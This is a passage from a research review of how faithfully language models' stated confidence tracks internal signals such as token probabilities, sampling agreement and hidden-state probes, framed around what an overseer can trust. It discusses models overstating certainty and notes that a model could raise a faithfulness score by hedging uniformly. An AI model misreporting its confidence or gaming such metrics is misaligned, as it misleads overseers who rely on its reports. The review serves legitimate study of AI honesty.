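When a model hedges in words instead of giving a number, researchers mostly use the faithfulness score introduced earlier. With $d_i$ for how decisive the wording of claim $i$ sounds, the score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |d_i - c_i|$$

This score is 1 minus the distance, so it misses whatever the distance misses. If we treat the stated numbers above as decisiveness, Model A scores 0.77 and Model B scores 0.96.

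The average of $F$ also depends on how hard the questions are. If a model never hedges, its $F$ on each answer equals its internal confidence, so the average might be 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones without any change in how the model words its answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) adjusts for this with conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, averages $F$ within each bin, and then averages the bins with equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, and its average over all ten bins is 0.5.

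They use 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has nothing to do with confidence. That is right for a model that never hedges, and for one that picks at random between total certainty and total doubt. Other kinds of uninformative wording score higher. If a model conveys the same decisiveness $d$ in every claim, and the bins cover the whole range from 0 to 1, a little calculus gives

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

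which is 0.50 for $d = 1$, 0.66 for $d = 0.8$ and 0.75 for $d = 0.5$. Choosing the decisiveness uniformly at random gives 0.67. A model could therefore climb from 0.50 to 0.66 by hedging every sentence slightly and equally, which tells a reader nothing about which sentences to doubt. Any score up to 0.75 needs a correlation alongside it before it counts as evidence that the wording follows the confidence.

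cMFG can also be too harsh. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that it penalises models whose internal confidence stays within a narrow range, even if they are perfectly faithful there. Suppose a perfectly faithful model always has an internal confidence between 0.8 and 1. It fills only two of the ten bins, and if the empty ones count as 0, its cMFG is 0.2. A newer version, cMFG\*, averages only over the range $S$ that the model actually uses:

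$$\text{cMFG}^* = \frac{1}{|S|}\int_S \mathbb{E}\left[F \mid c = v\right]\,dv$$

This raises the baseline, though. On the range from 0.8 to 1, a model that never hedges would score 0.90, so a fair baseline for cMFG\* has to be worked out for each model's own range instead of being set at 0.5.

### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

Early studies tested which reading was closer to the truth, and stated confidence did surprisingly well. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five models tuned with human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. Few of these models exposed token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. Their "model probability" is therefore a measure of sampling consistency.

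On trivia, GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its sampled probability, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 against 0.078. On science questions the two were close, at 0.201 and 0.219, until the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, which cut the stated confidence's ECE to 0.056. At least some of the advantage therefore came from making the model list alternatives. When Claude 1 was asked for a single guess on science questions, its sampled probability was better calibrated than its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.216 against 0.265. An overseer who used sampling to correct GPT-4's stated confidence on trivia would have moved it towards the less calibrated measure.

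Tian and colleagues scored both readings against correct answers, which doesn't show how often the two differ on a given question. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement between the readings directly, using Spearman's ρ between option probability and their six-phrase certainty scale on five sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 averaged 0.42. Three successive versions of GPT-3 averaged about −0.01, 0.16 and 0.33, and two small open models averaged roughly 0. Agreement was clearly better in the later models, but even at 0.42 the two readings differ widely on many answers.

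One of their examples suggests that some of these differences are harmless. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", a model gave the option "School" a token-probability confidence of 0.99 but then rated its certainty in the answer at only 0.20. Both numbers seem reasonable to me. "School" is plainly the best option on the list, which is what the token probability measured. The certainty rating may well have measured whether anyone can know where "you" met a friend, and nobody can.

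In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four models answer real search queries and label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". Llama2-7B labeled its answers "certain" 81% of the time and was right 30% of the time. The rank correlation between this label and the answer's token probability was 0.22 to 0.37 across the four models. When the researchers sorted the answers by token probability, split them into ten equal groups and correlated the group averages, the correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.95.

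Averaging raises the correlation because it cancels out variation between questions. If a model says "certain" slightly more often when its token probabilities are high, the ten group averages will correlate strongly even though the label is a poor guide to any one answer. Averaging did not raise the correlation in every case. When GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct answered questions about celebrities' parents, the correlation was 0.13 over single answers and 0.12 over the ten groups.

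### Single answers in 2026

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on a much larger scale in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They tested 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and two tasks with free-form answers. For classification, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, and they compared the stated confidence with the softmax probability of the chosen option. They used up to 200 questions from each of the five larger sets and every question from the rest.

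The average values of the two readings for each combination of task, model and prompt correlated at 0.48. Across single answers, the mean correlation was only 0.135, which means that one reading accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in the other. An overseer who saw only the averages would overestimate how well the readings agree on the single theorem or diagnosis she has to judge.

The study also contains a real version of the conflict between Models A and B. The table compares base models with the instruct models made from them:

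| | Base | Instruct | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and option probability | 0.118 | 0.172 | Instruct, though the difference narrowly misses significance (p = 0.054) |
| Distance between the two | 0.241 | 0.271 | Base |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | Base |

Whether instruction tuning makes stated confidence more faithful depends on the measure, probably because of how widely the scores spread. In a regression over 363 settings, a wider spread of stated confidence went with a higher correlation with token probabilities, but also with a larger distance from them. If a model rates every answer 9 out of 10, its scores can't rank the answers, but they stay close to token probabilities that are also near 1. If it uses the whole scale, its scores can rank answers much as the token probabilities do and still differ widely from them in size.

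Zhang and colleagues expected the correlation between stated and token-probability confidence to be higher on easier tasks. The pooled estimate was in that direction, but its 95% interval ran from well below 0 to well above it. The effect became significant only after they dropped one task, Ruin Names, in which models choose the funniest edit of a name. Models did rather badly on that task, yet their two confidence readings agreed unusually well. The researchers suspect that both readings may depend on how familiar a name looks, which would make them agree without making either informative about the right answer.

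On free-form answers, stated confidence usually agreed more closely with semantic entropy over five samples in instruct models than in base models. Agreement was higher on trivia than on conversational questions.

### Which way the gap points

Correlations don't show which reading is higher. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the readings in five open instruct models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five versions of each prompt and 500 questions for each combination of model, prompt and benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test with ten options per question, every model's stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above its token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above its accuracy. Stated confidence was still higher when the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, and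 the gap changed by less than 10 points in four of the five models.

| MMLU-Pro | ECE, stated | ECE, token probability | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.783 | 0.497 | 0.286 | 0.157 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.673 | 0.315 | 0.358 | 0.259 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.416 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.625 | 0.085 | 0.540 | 0.227 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.707 | 0.125 | 0.582 | 0.275 |

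Of the five models, Gemma-3-4B had the worst stated confidence but the smallest difference between the two ECEs, because its token probabilities were badly overconfident too. When a model is overconfident on nearly every question, this difference is roughly its confidence gap. An overseer without an answer key who ranked the models by confidence gap would therefore probably have worried least about Gemma-3-4B.

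The large gaps came from MMLU-Pro, a hard test. On four easier benchmarks, the difference between the two ECEs was near 0 or negative for most models, though individual results were both positive and negative. The MMLU-Pro results therefore don't show that models overstate their confidence in general, but hard questions are where an overseer most needs a reliable signal.

The gap also depends on how internal confidence is defined. The ECEs above use the option probability. When Karmakar and Chatterjee repeated the calculation with the raw probability of the letter, the ECE changed by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral-7B on a sentiment test, from 0.066 to 0.891. Studies call both versions "token-probability calibration", so gaps from two studies may not be comparable.

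*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports an even starker contrast between token probabilities and stated confidence. Two models with about 2 billion parameters were shown 100 food photos, clean and with 18 kinds of damage such as blur, glare and darkness, and chose each dish from four options. The average stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On clean photos, its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.49 for its stated confidence.

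That comparison is weaker than it looks because the model got 99 of the 100 clean photos right. The 0.92 only means that its single wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the right ones. Three of the four conditions in which Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust also had 99% accuracy, and the results are less clear in the conditions with more errors. Under the strongest glare, where the model made 13 errors, token probability still did better than stated confidence (0.91 against 0.69), but the confidence intervals overlap. In the darkest photos, the model was right only 22% of the time but stated an average confidence of 0.87, and token probability did no better than stated confidence (0.62 against 0.68). The finding that stated confidence stays nearly constant is well supported. The idea that the model's internal signals are a better guide to whether it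 is right is less so, particularly for the darkest photos, where a better guide would have mattered most.

### A pre-registered audit

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, fixed five hypotheses and the rules for passing them before running their experiment. This guarded against trying many analyses and reporting the striking ones, which most of these studies could have done. The experiment tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six question sets: popular facts, obscure facts, SimpleQA (short factual questions written to be hard), school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition mathematics. This gave 30 combinations of model and question set, or cells, with 500 questions in each.

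The researchers took three readings of each question: the model's stated confidence, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained the probe to predict whether the ten answers would disagree more than usual for that cell, so it estimates self-consistency and does not directly measure correctness.

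Across all test questions, raw stated confidence and the probe had a Spearman correlation of 0.086. The probe and sampling agreed moderately in most cells, which is unsurprising because the probe's training target came from the samples.

After the researchers calibrated each reading within each cell, the same correlation rose from 0.086 to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells. If a model gets 10% of one question set right and 60% of another, calibration pulls both readings towards 0.1 on the first set and 0.6 on the second. The readings then correlate strongly over the two sets combined, even if they are unrelated within each. The calibration also used the correct answers, so an overseer without an answer key could have computed only the uncalibrated correlation of 0.086.

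**Question formats.** The researchers asked for stated confidence in three ways:

- Format A asked for a whole number from 0 to 100.
- Format B asked for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea".
- Format C let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

If all three readings measured the same confidence, they should have correlated strongly. The researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum correlation. The correlations were 0.126 between A and B, 0.247 between B and C, and −0.069 between A and C.

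Format C is the most informative of the three because it penalizes wrong answers. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points from answering, so it should answer whenever it is more than 67% confident. In format A, the models stated a confidence of 90 or more on 13,121 of the 15,000 questions, but they passed on 26.8% of those questions in format C. A model that was at least 90% confident and understood the scoring would have answered. Either the models didn't act on the confidence they stated, or small models are bad at turning a scoring rule into a decision, and the experiment doesn't show which.

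Other studies found that changing the prompt changes stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question, and all three raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with the option probability, the internal measure. Telling the model to reflect its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. When the example answers in the prompt all had the same confidence score, the model's own scores bunched together, which weakened the correlation. Removing the confidence question left accuracy unchanged and had little effect on the option probabilities. The wording of the prompt can also determine whether there is a stated confidence to compare. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that under one rewording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence on 0.2% of the questions in the sentiment test.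 Under three other versions of the prompt, the share ranged from 29% to 100% across the five benchmarks.

**Types of disagreement.** Stable types of disagreement would help an overseer, but the pattern Ghosh and colleagues found did not replicate across cells. They had predicted four types by splitting stated confidence and sampling agreement into high and low at 0.5. The type that matters most here is high stated confidence with low agreement, which they call performative certainty. Among 831 questions, they found 9 cases of it, all from one cell, and 90 cases of the opposite type, excessive hedging, all from two other cells.

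The ten-to-one ratio is also mostly an effect of the cutoff. In eight of the nine cells, the calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so no question there could count as high in stated confidence. Without the cutoff, the difference between the two readings averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. An average near 0 is expected after calibration, because two calibrated readings on the same questions must both average to the model's accuracy. Nothing about the questions predicted the difference, including their length and whether they contained a date, a number or several names.

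**Calibration and ranking.** The researchers also expected sampling to be the best calibrated reading and stated confidence the worst. ECE could barely tell the three apart over the whole test split, so this hypothesis failed as well. On the 842 questions with all three readings, the results after calibration were:

| | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
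|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, so it is higher when scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had the best ECE but half the resolution of sampling. Both results came from its staying near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, much like Scheme A in the table of invented confidences, which gives every answer 0.60. Sampling had the best Brier score but needed about ten times the computation.

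To check what the probes detect, the researchers also trained a classifier on the words of the question alone, without access to the model's hidden states. It used TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it appears in the question and how rare it is elsewhere. In 12 of the 24 valid cells, including 9 of the 11 on factual questions, the probe at the first layer where it became useful did no better than this classifier. A question about an obscure person may contain words that reveal its difficulty, and a probe could succeed by picking up the same clue.

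Probes at deeper layers did better. In all 24 cells, the best layer's AUROC was above the word-count score, by 0.04 to 0.13 in the factual cells. That comparison favors the probes somewhat, because it takes the best of 21 layers on a fairly small set of questions. It still suggests that the hidden states contain some information about self-consistency that the question's wording doesn't, though less than a probe's score alone would imply. Where word counts do about as well as the probe, the probe may mainly be detecting hard questions, and the earlier caution about gaps measured with such probes applies.

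The fifth hypothesis, which compared the base and instruct versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, couldn't be tested because the base model used only two of format B's five labels. The audit covers only one family of small models, and its comparison of all three readings uses 10 of the 30 cells.

### Larger models and hedged language

Most of these studies use small open models, because researchers need the weights to read hidden states and small models take little compute to run many times. Evidence on larger models comes mainly from hedging, which researchers can compare with repeated samples without access to the model's internals.

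In 2024 Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Google's Gemini on factual questions. They estimated internal confidence from 20 extra samples per question. With an ordinary prompt the models never hedged, even on questions where their samples often contradicted one another, and cMFG was 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the score in a few cases, with a best of 0.70 for Gemini Ultra on questions that included many obscure facts. But decisiveness and internal confidence were only weakly correlated, so much of the gain could have come from hedging in the wrong places. *MetaFaith* (2025) found similar results, with scores at or below 0.5 when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty and up to 0.2 higher when it did.

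In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues still describe current models as far from matching their wording to their internal confidence. The 2024 cMFG scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, but by the formula above, a model that gave every claim the same mild hedge would also score within that range. Such scores alone are therefore not enough to determine how large the mismatch is, or whether a model's wording carries any information about its confidence in particular answers.

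*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* measured the sampling consistency that each hedge stood for in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different hedges stood for nearly the same consistency. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the hedges' values within a question set was only 8% of their mean, and in GPT-5 it was 16%. The paper counted "no hedge" as one of the hedges, and on that basis most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from one question set to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without "no hedge", the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. Much of the similarity in ranking therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and a reader could learn little from whether the model wrote "probably" or "I think".

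Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, raise a further problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* scored the decisiveness of each step and compared it with three internal readings. One combined token probabilities with hidden states and carried confidence forward from earlier steps. The second used only the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. For the third, the researchers gave the model the question and its own steps so far, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the step it had originally written. The table gives two of the results:

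| | Decisiveness | Hidden states and token probabilities | Token probabilities only | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, olympiad mathematics | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| QwQ-32B, expert questions (HLE) | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

On olympiad mathematics, the DeepSeek model's wording was 10 points more confident than sampling indicated and 7 points less confident than the token probabilities. The traces are identical in both comparisons, so whether the model overstated its confidence depends entirely on which internal reading is used. On the expert questions, QwQ-32B's wording was less confident than all three internal readings, by 6 to 28 points. Its final answers there were right only 11% of the time, so its hesitant wording was, if anything, closer to its accuracy than any of the internal readings were. That comparison is loose, because decisiveness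 is averaged over all the steps, and many steps can be sound in a solution that ends up wrong.

Some of the disagreement may come from the arbitrary scaling of the token-probability reading. This reading takes the average log-probability of the likeliest tokens, reverses its sign, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1, but another divisor would have been just as defensible. Across all five question sets, QwQ-32B had an average reading of 0.694 and an average decisiveness of 0.628, so it appears to understate its confidence by about 7 points. If few steps reached the cap, dividing by 10 would have lowered the reading to about 0.56, and the model would have appeared to overstate its confidence by about 7 points.

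## Why stated and internal confidence come apart

If a model states 95% confidence in "Mercury" and an internal reading gives 70%, the gap alone doesn't show why the two numbers differ. The cause matters to an overseer because it affects which number to trust more. Researchers offer three main explanations, and all three could be true of the same model.

| Explanation | How the gap arises | Evidence that would support it |
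|---|---|---|
| Readout failure | The hidden states contain a good estimate of whether the answer is right, but it doesn't reach the stated number | A probe predicts correctness much better than the stated number does, and the model uses the signal that the probe found |
| Separate self-evaluation | The model judges its answer in a second computation, apart from the one that produced the answer's token probabilities | Changing hidden states formed after the answer changes the stated number, and the number carries information that token probabilities lack |
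| Distortion | Instruction tuning or the wording of the prompt pushes the stated number up or down | The number changes with the training or the prompt while the question and answer stay the same |

If stated and internal confidence disagree because of readout failure, the internal reading is the better guide. If the cause is separate self-evaluation, the overseer has two estimates made in different ways, and either could be more accurate. If the cause is distortion, she has to work out how far the stated number has moved and in which direction.

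Correlations between the readings fit all three explanations, so researchers intervene on the hidden states. In activation steering, they subtract the average hidden state in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases, then add the resulting vector to the model's hidden states as it runs. If the stated number changes, the vector's direction influences it.

### The case for readout failure

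Miao and Ungar make the fullest case for readout failure in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using separate prompts. One prompt asked only for an answer. Another asked how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to solve it. They took hidden states from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

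To train the accuracy probe, Miao and Ungar had the model answer each question 50 times and fitted a ridge regression to the share of right answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on held-out questions ($R^2 = 0.55$). A second probe, fitted to the stated confidence, reached an $R^2$ of 0.85. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy, but that the process that writes its stated confidence doesn't use it.

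We should expect a cosine near 0 between any two unrelated directions. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.017, and about 98% of random pairs would have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04. The result is therefore consistent with the two probes being unrelated, and it doesn't suggest that the model keeps accuracy and confidence apart in any special way.

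Even probes at right angles can give similar outputs. The correlation between the outputs of probes with weights $w_a$ and $w_c$ is

$$\text{corr} = \frac{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_a}\,\sqrt{w_c^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their components vary together. Suppose one probe reads only the first component and the other reads only the second. Their weights are at right angles, but if the two components have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, so do the probes' outputs.

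Miao and Ungar address much of this in an appendix, which gives better evidence than the headline cosine. They extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, then looked for the combinations of the top five of each that correlated most strongly on held-out questions. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and most layers fell between 0.23 and 0.36. The angles between the two sets of directions were about the same as between random sets. When they deleted all ten accuracy directions, the stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its $R^2$. When they deleted the confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. So in these models the stated number depends little on whatever the accuracy probe detects.

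### Whether the model knows but doesn't say

The accuracy probe is weak evidence that the model knows when it is likely to be wrong and fails to say so. Like the TruthfulQA probe, it was trained on the right answers, so it could have learned to predict errors from information inside the model that the model itself doesn't recognize as a sign of error. Similarly, a doctor can sometimes tell from the way a patient walks that he has a disease he knows nothing about.

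The separation between the probes is also weaker evidence of readout failure than it looks. If a model's stated confidence barely tracks its accuracy, a probe that predicts stated confidence and a probe that predicts accuracy will give nearly unrelated outputs, whatever the reason for the mismatch. This would happen whether the model evaluated its answers carelessly or had simply learned to write high numbers. The probes therefore mostly reproduce the mismatch in hidden states rather than explain it.

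Better evidence would show that the model uses the accuracy signal. The steering experiments in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* test the stated-confidence direction instead. The researchers gave the model each question in 11 versions, most with a note about how confident to be, such as an instruction to assume it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state when the stated confidence was below 25% from the average when it was above 75%. Adding the resulting vector to the base model Mistral-7B raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. The effect was sometimes much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where confidence on TruthfulQA ranged only from 53% to 64%.

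Comparing versions of the same question is a good control because it removes differences in difficulty and topic. But it also removes most of what distinguishes questions the model can solve from questions it can't. The remaining direction probably reflects how cautious the prompt told the model to be more than how likely the model is to succeed. The vectors added to the hidden states were also very large. By the paper's formula, the longest one in these tests was three quarters as long as a typical hidden state.

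The two-stage correction combines the accuracy probe with this steering:

1. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and estimates how often the model will get it right. Miao and Ungar rescale this estimate using held-out questions with known answers.
2. They look up how strong a push gives that stated confidence on average, and apply it while the model rates its confidence. They repeat this 50 times and average the numbers.

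On competition mathematics, the correction changed the ECE as follows, in percentage points:

| Base model | Token probability | Stated, no steering | Stated, with steering | Reduction from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar report a 4- to 7-fold improvement, although these figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6. The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the model was withholding a better estimate. The steering sets the stated number to roughly the probe's estimate, so the stated number is well calibrated if the probe is. An overseer could read the probe directly instead of steering, and would need labelled questions either way.

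As with GPT-4 on trivia, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities, which had by far the worst calibration in the table.

### Doubt that reaches words but not numbers

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) gives firmer support, in a much smaller model, for a narrower kind of readout failure, in which the model expresses doubt in words but not in its number. The study gave Qwen3-4B 450 short stories in which logic settles whether the model should be certain. In one type, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it isn't in the black one. The model can't know whether the stamp is in the yellow case, so it should express doubt. In the other type, the story rules out both the white and black cases, so the model should be certain.

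The model could express doubt in three ways: with words such as "might", by answering "I don't know", or with a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the story left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave scores.

To find out why, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, networks trained to imitate part of a model's layers with many units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often interpret these units, called features, individually. The team found 20 features that were more active in the uncertain stories and pushed the model towards words such as "might". When they switched these off, correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to 0%. Switching off the top 20 certainty features changed nothing. They conclude that the model expresses certainty by default, through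 many features that are active in both kinds of story, and that a small group of features overrides this default to express doubt, so the model sounds sure if those features are too weak.

They then tripled the activity of the uncertainty features on the stories where the model had been wrongly certain:

| How the model expresses doubt | Errors before | Corrected by boosting the features |
|---|---|---|
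| Words | 34 | 32 |
| Abstaining | 82 | 30 |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Features that control the model's words also affect whether it abstains, but they almost never change its score. This fits readout failure better than the orthogonal probes do, because the model itself uses the signal. The model gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 on these errors, so boosting the features had little chance of changing the score. An overseer comparing the model's hedges with its scores would find a large gap, mostly because the score rarely changes.

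An important weakness of the test, however, is that its scoring prompt asks how confident the model is "about the answer to the yes/no question", and a model might reasonably be certain that the story doesn't settle it. Some of the 5s could mean "I am sure this can't be known". The researchers also tested only one model, which had 4 billion parameters and its reasoning mode off, and they cite evidence that larger size and step-by-step reasoning reduce overconfidence.

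### An evaluation stored after the answer

Neither explanation so far establishes when the model forms the confidence it states. Researchers at Google DeepMind study this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mainly by testing Gemma 3 27B, one of the company's open models, on trivia questions. Their prompt contains a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence categories and the word "Confidence:". The model completes it with a category such as "Almost certain".

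The model could evaluate its answer only when it reaches "Confidence:", by looking back at the question and the answer, or it could evaluate the answer as it reads it and store the result for later. Researchers can test this at the line break after the answer. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state at the line break can't contain a response to the list of categories, which comes later. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have stored something useful there before the request arrived.

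The researchers intervened on the line break in five ways and used the token after it as a control:

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added a direction separating highly rated answers from low-rated ones | Ratings moved up or down, most at layers 21 to 25 of 62; steering the control did nothing |
| Patching | Corrupted the answer, which sent confidence to the lowest category, then restored the original state at one token | Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence; restoring the control recovered none |
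| Noising | Replaced the state with an average over many questions | Ratings became partly disrupted; the control had no effect |
| Swapping | Inserted the state from a highly rated answer into a low-rated one, and the reverse | Ratings moved towards those of the other answer, more than in swaps between answers with similar ratings |
| Attention blocking | Stopped the final colon from reading the line break | With a short prompt, about 21% of ratings changed, against about 10% for the control |

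Steering the final colon also worked, but at later layers, about 30 to 35. This fits the idea that the model stores an evaluation at the line break and retrieves it just before it gives its rating. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did, so the model doesn't seem to work out its confidence from scratch at the end.

The swap result is the most informative because the recipient's question and answer stayed the same. If the line break stored only the answer's content, inserting a state from another question should disrupt the rating without moving it in a particular direction.

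Storage at the line break is only part of the mechanism. With the full prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, and the researchers suspect that the information travels through the many tokens in between. Patching recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence at that layer. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, noising the line break had no more effect than noising the control, probably because the reasoning text before the answer already carried the same information. Swaps there had an effect mainly when they raised low ratings, perhaps because the model rated nearly everything "Almost certain".

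The researchers describe the evaluation as automatic, which may be slightly too strong. The prompt begins with a notice that the model will see an answer it gave earlier, which hints that a judgement is coming.

### How much the stored evaluation adds

The next question is whether the stored evaluation is just a copy of the token probabilities. The researchers fitted regressions that predicted the stated confidence from the token probabilities alone, and from those probabilities together with the hidden state at the line break. The difference is what the hidden state adds:

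$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{token probabilities}}$$

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the highest, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. At the best layer, the hidden state explained another 38%. That 38% may well be an underestimate, because with a different penalty on large weights in the regression, the hidden state at the same line break explained about 75% of the variation on its own.

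This favours a separate self-evaluation. So does the finding that steering, patching and noising the token just before the answer had no effect on the stated confidence, even though that token's hidden state produces the probabilities of the answer's first token. A model could therefore give "Mercury" a token-probability confidence of 70% and then state 95% because it evaluated its finished answer separately, not because it misreported the 70%.

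A separate evaluation may not be a better one. In this experiment, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability. Much of the extra 38% therefore seems to reflect something other than correctness. The familiarity of the topic and the form of the answer could both contribute. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* cites earlier work in which choosing an answer raised a model's confidence in it, much as people tend to remember their own choices as better than they were.

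These results don't contradict those of Miao and Ungar, because the two teams asked different questions. Miao and Ungar asked whether the model could solve a problem, without showing it an answer, while the DeepMind team asked whether a given answer was right. An overseer who computes a confidence gap for an answer is in the same situation as the DeepMind team, because the model has a specific answer to evaluate.

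### Abstaining as a test of both signals

If a model really has a second evaluation, it should affect what the model does as well as what it says. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting models decline to answer. They turned SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen.

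Each model first had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave that option and rescaled it using 1,000 other questions with known answers. In a separate prompt, the model rated its confidence in its answer using the same ten categories as in the trivia experiment. Later, it saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and was told to use it if no answer was clearly correct. The researchers then tested how well each confidence measure predicted whether the model would abstain.

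In the table, fit is pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 if the predictors don't help and rises as they predict abstention better. The controls are the question's difficulty, the meaning of its wording, and how easily Wikipedia searches find relevant text.

| Model | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated | Fit, controls only | Fit, with token probability | Fit, with stated | Fit, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
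| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it would be wrong to call it the model's hidden knowledge of its mistakes. But it predicted abstention about as well as token probability did, and in all four models the two together predicted abstention better than either alone. This counts against the idea that the stated number is just a habit of speech. Whatever produces the number also seems to influence whether the model commits to an answer, which favours a separate self-evaluation.

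The rescaling raised the correlation between token probability and stated confidence from 0.15–0.23 to 0.32–0.43, but it needed an answer key. An overseer with no labelled questions would have only the weaker correlation.

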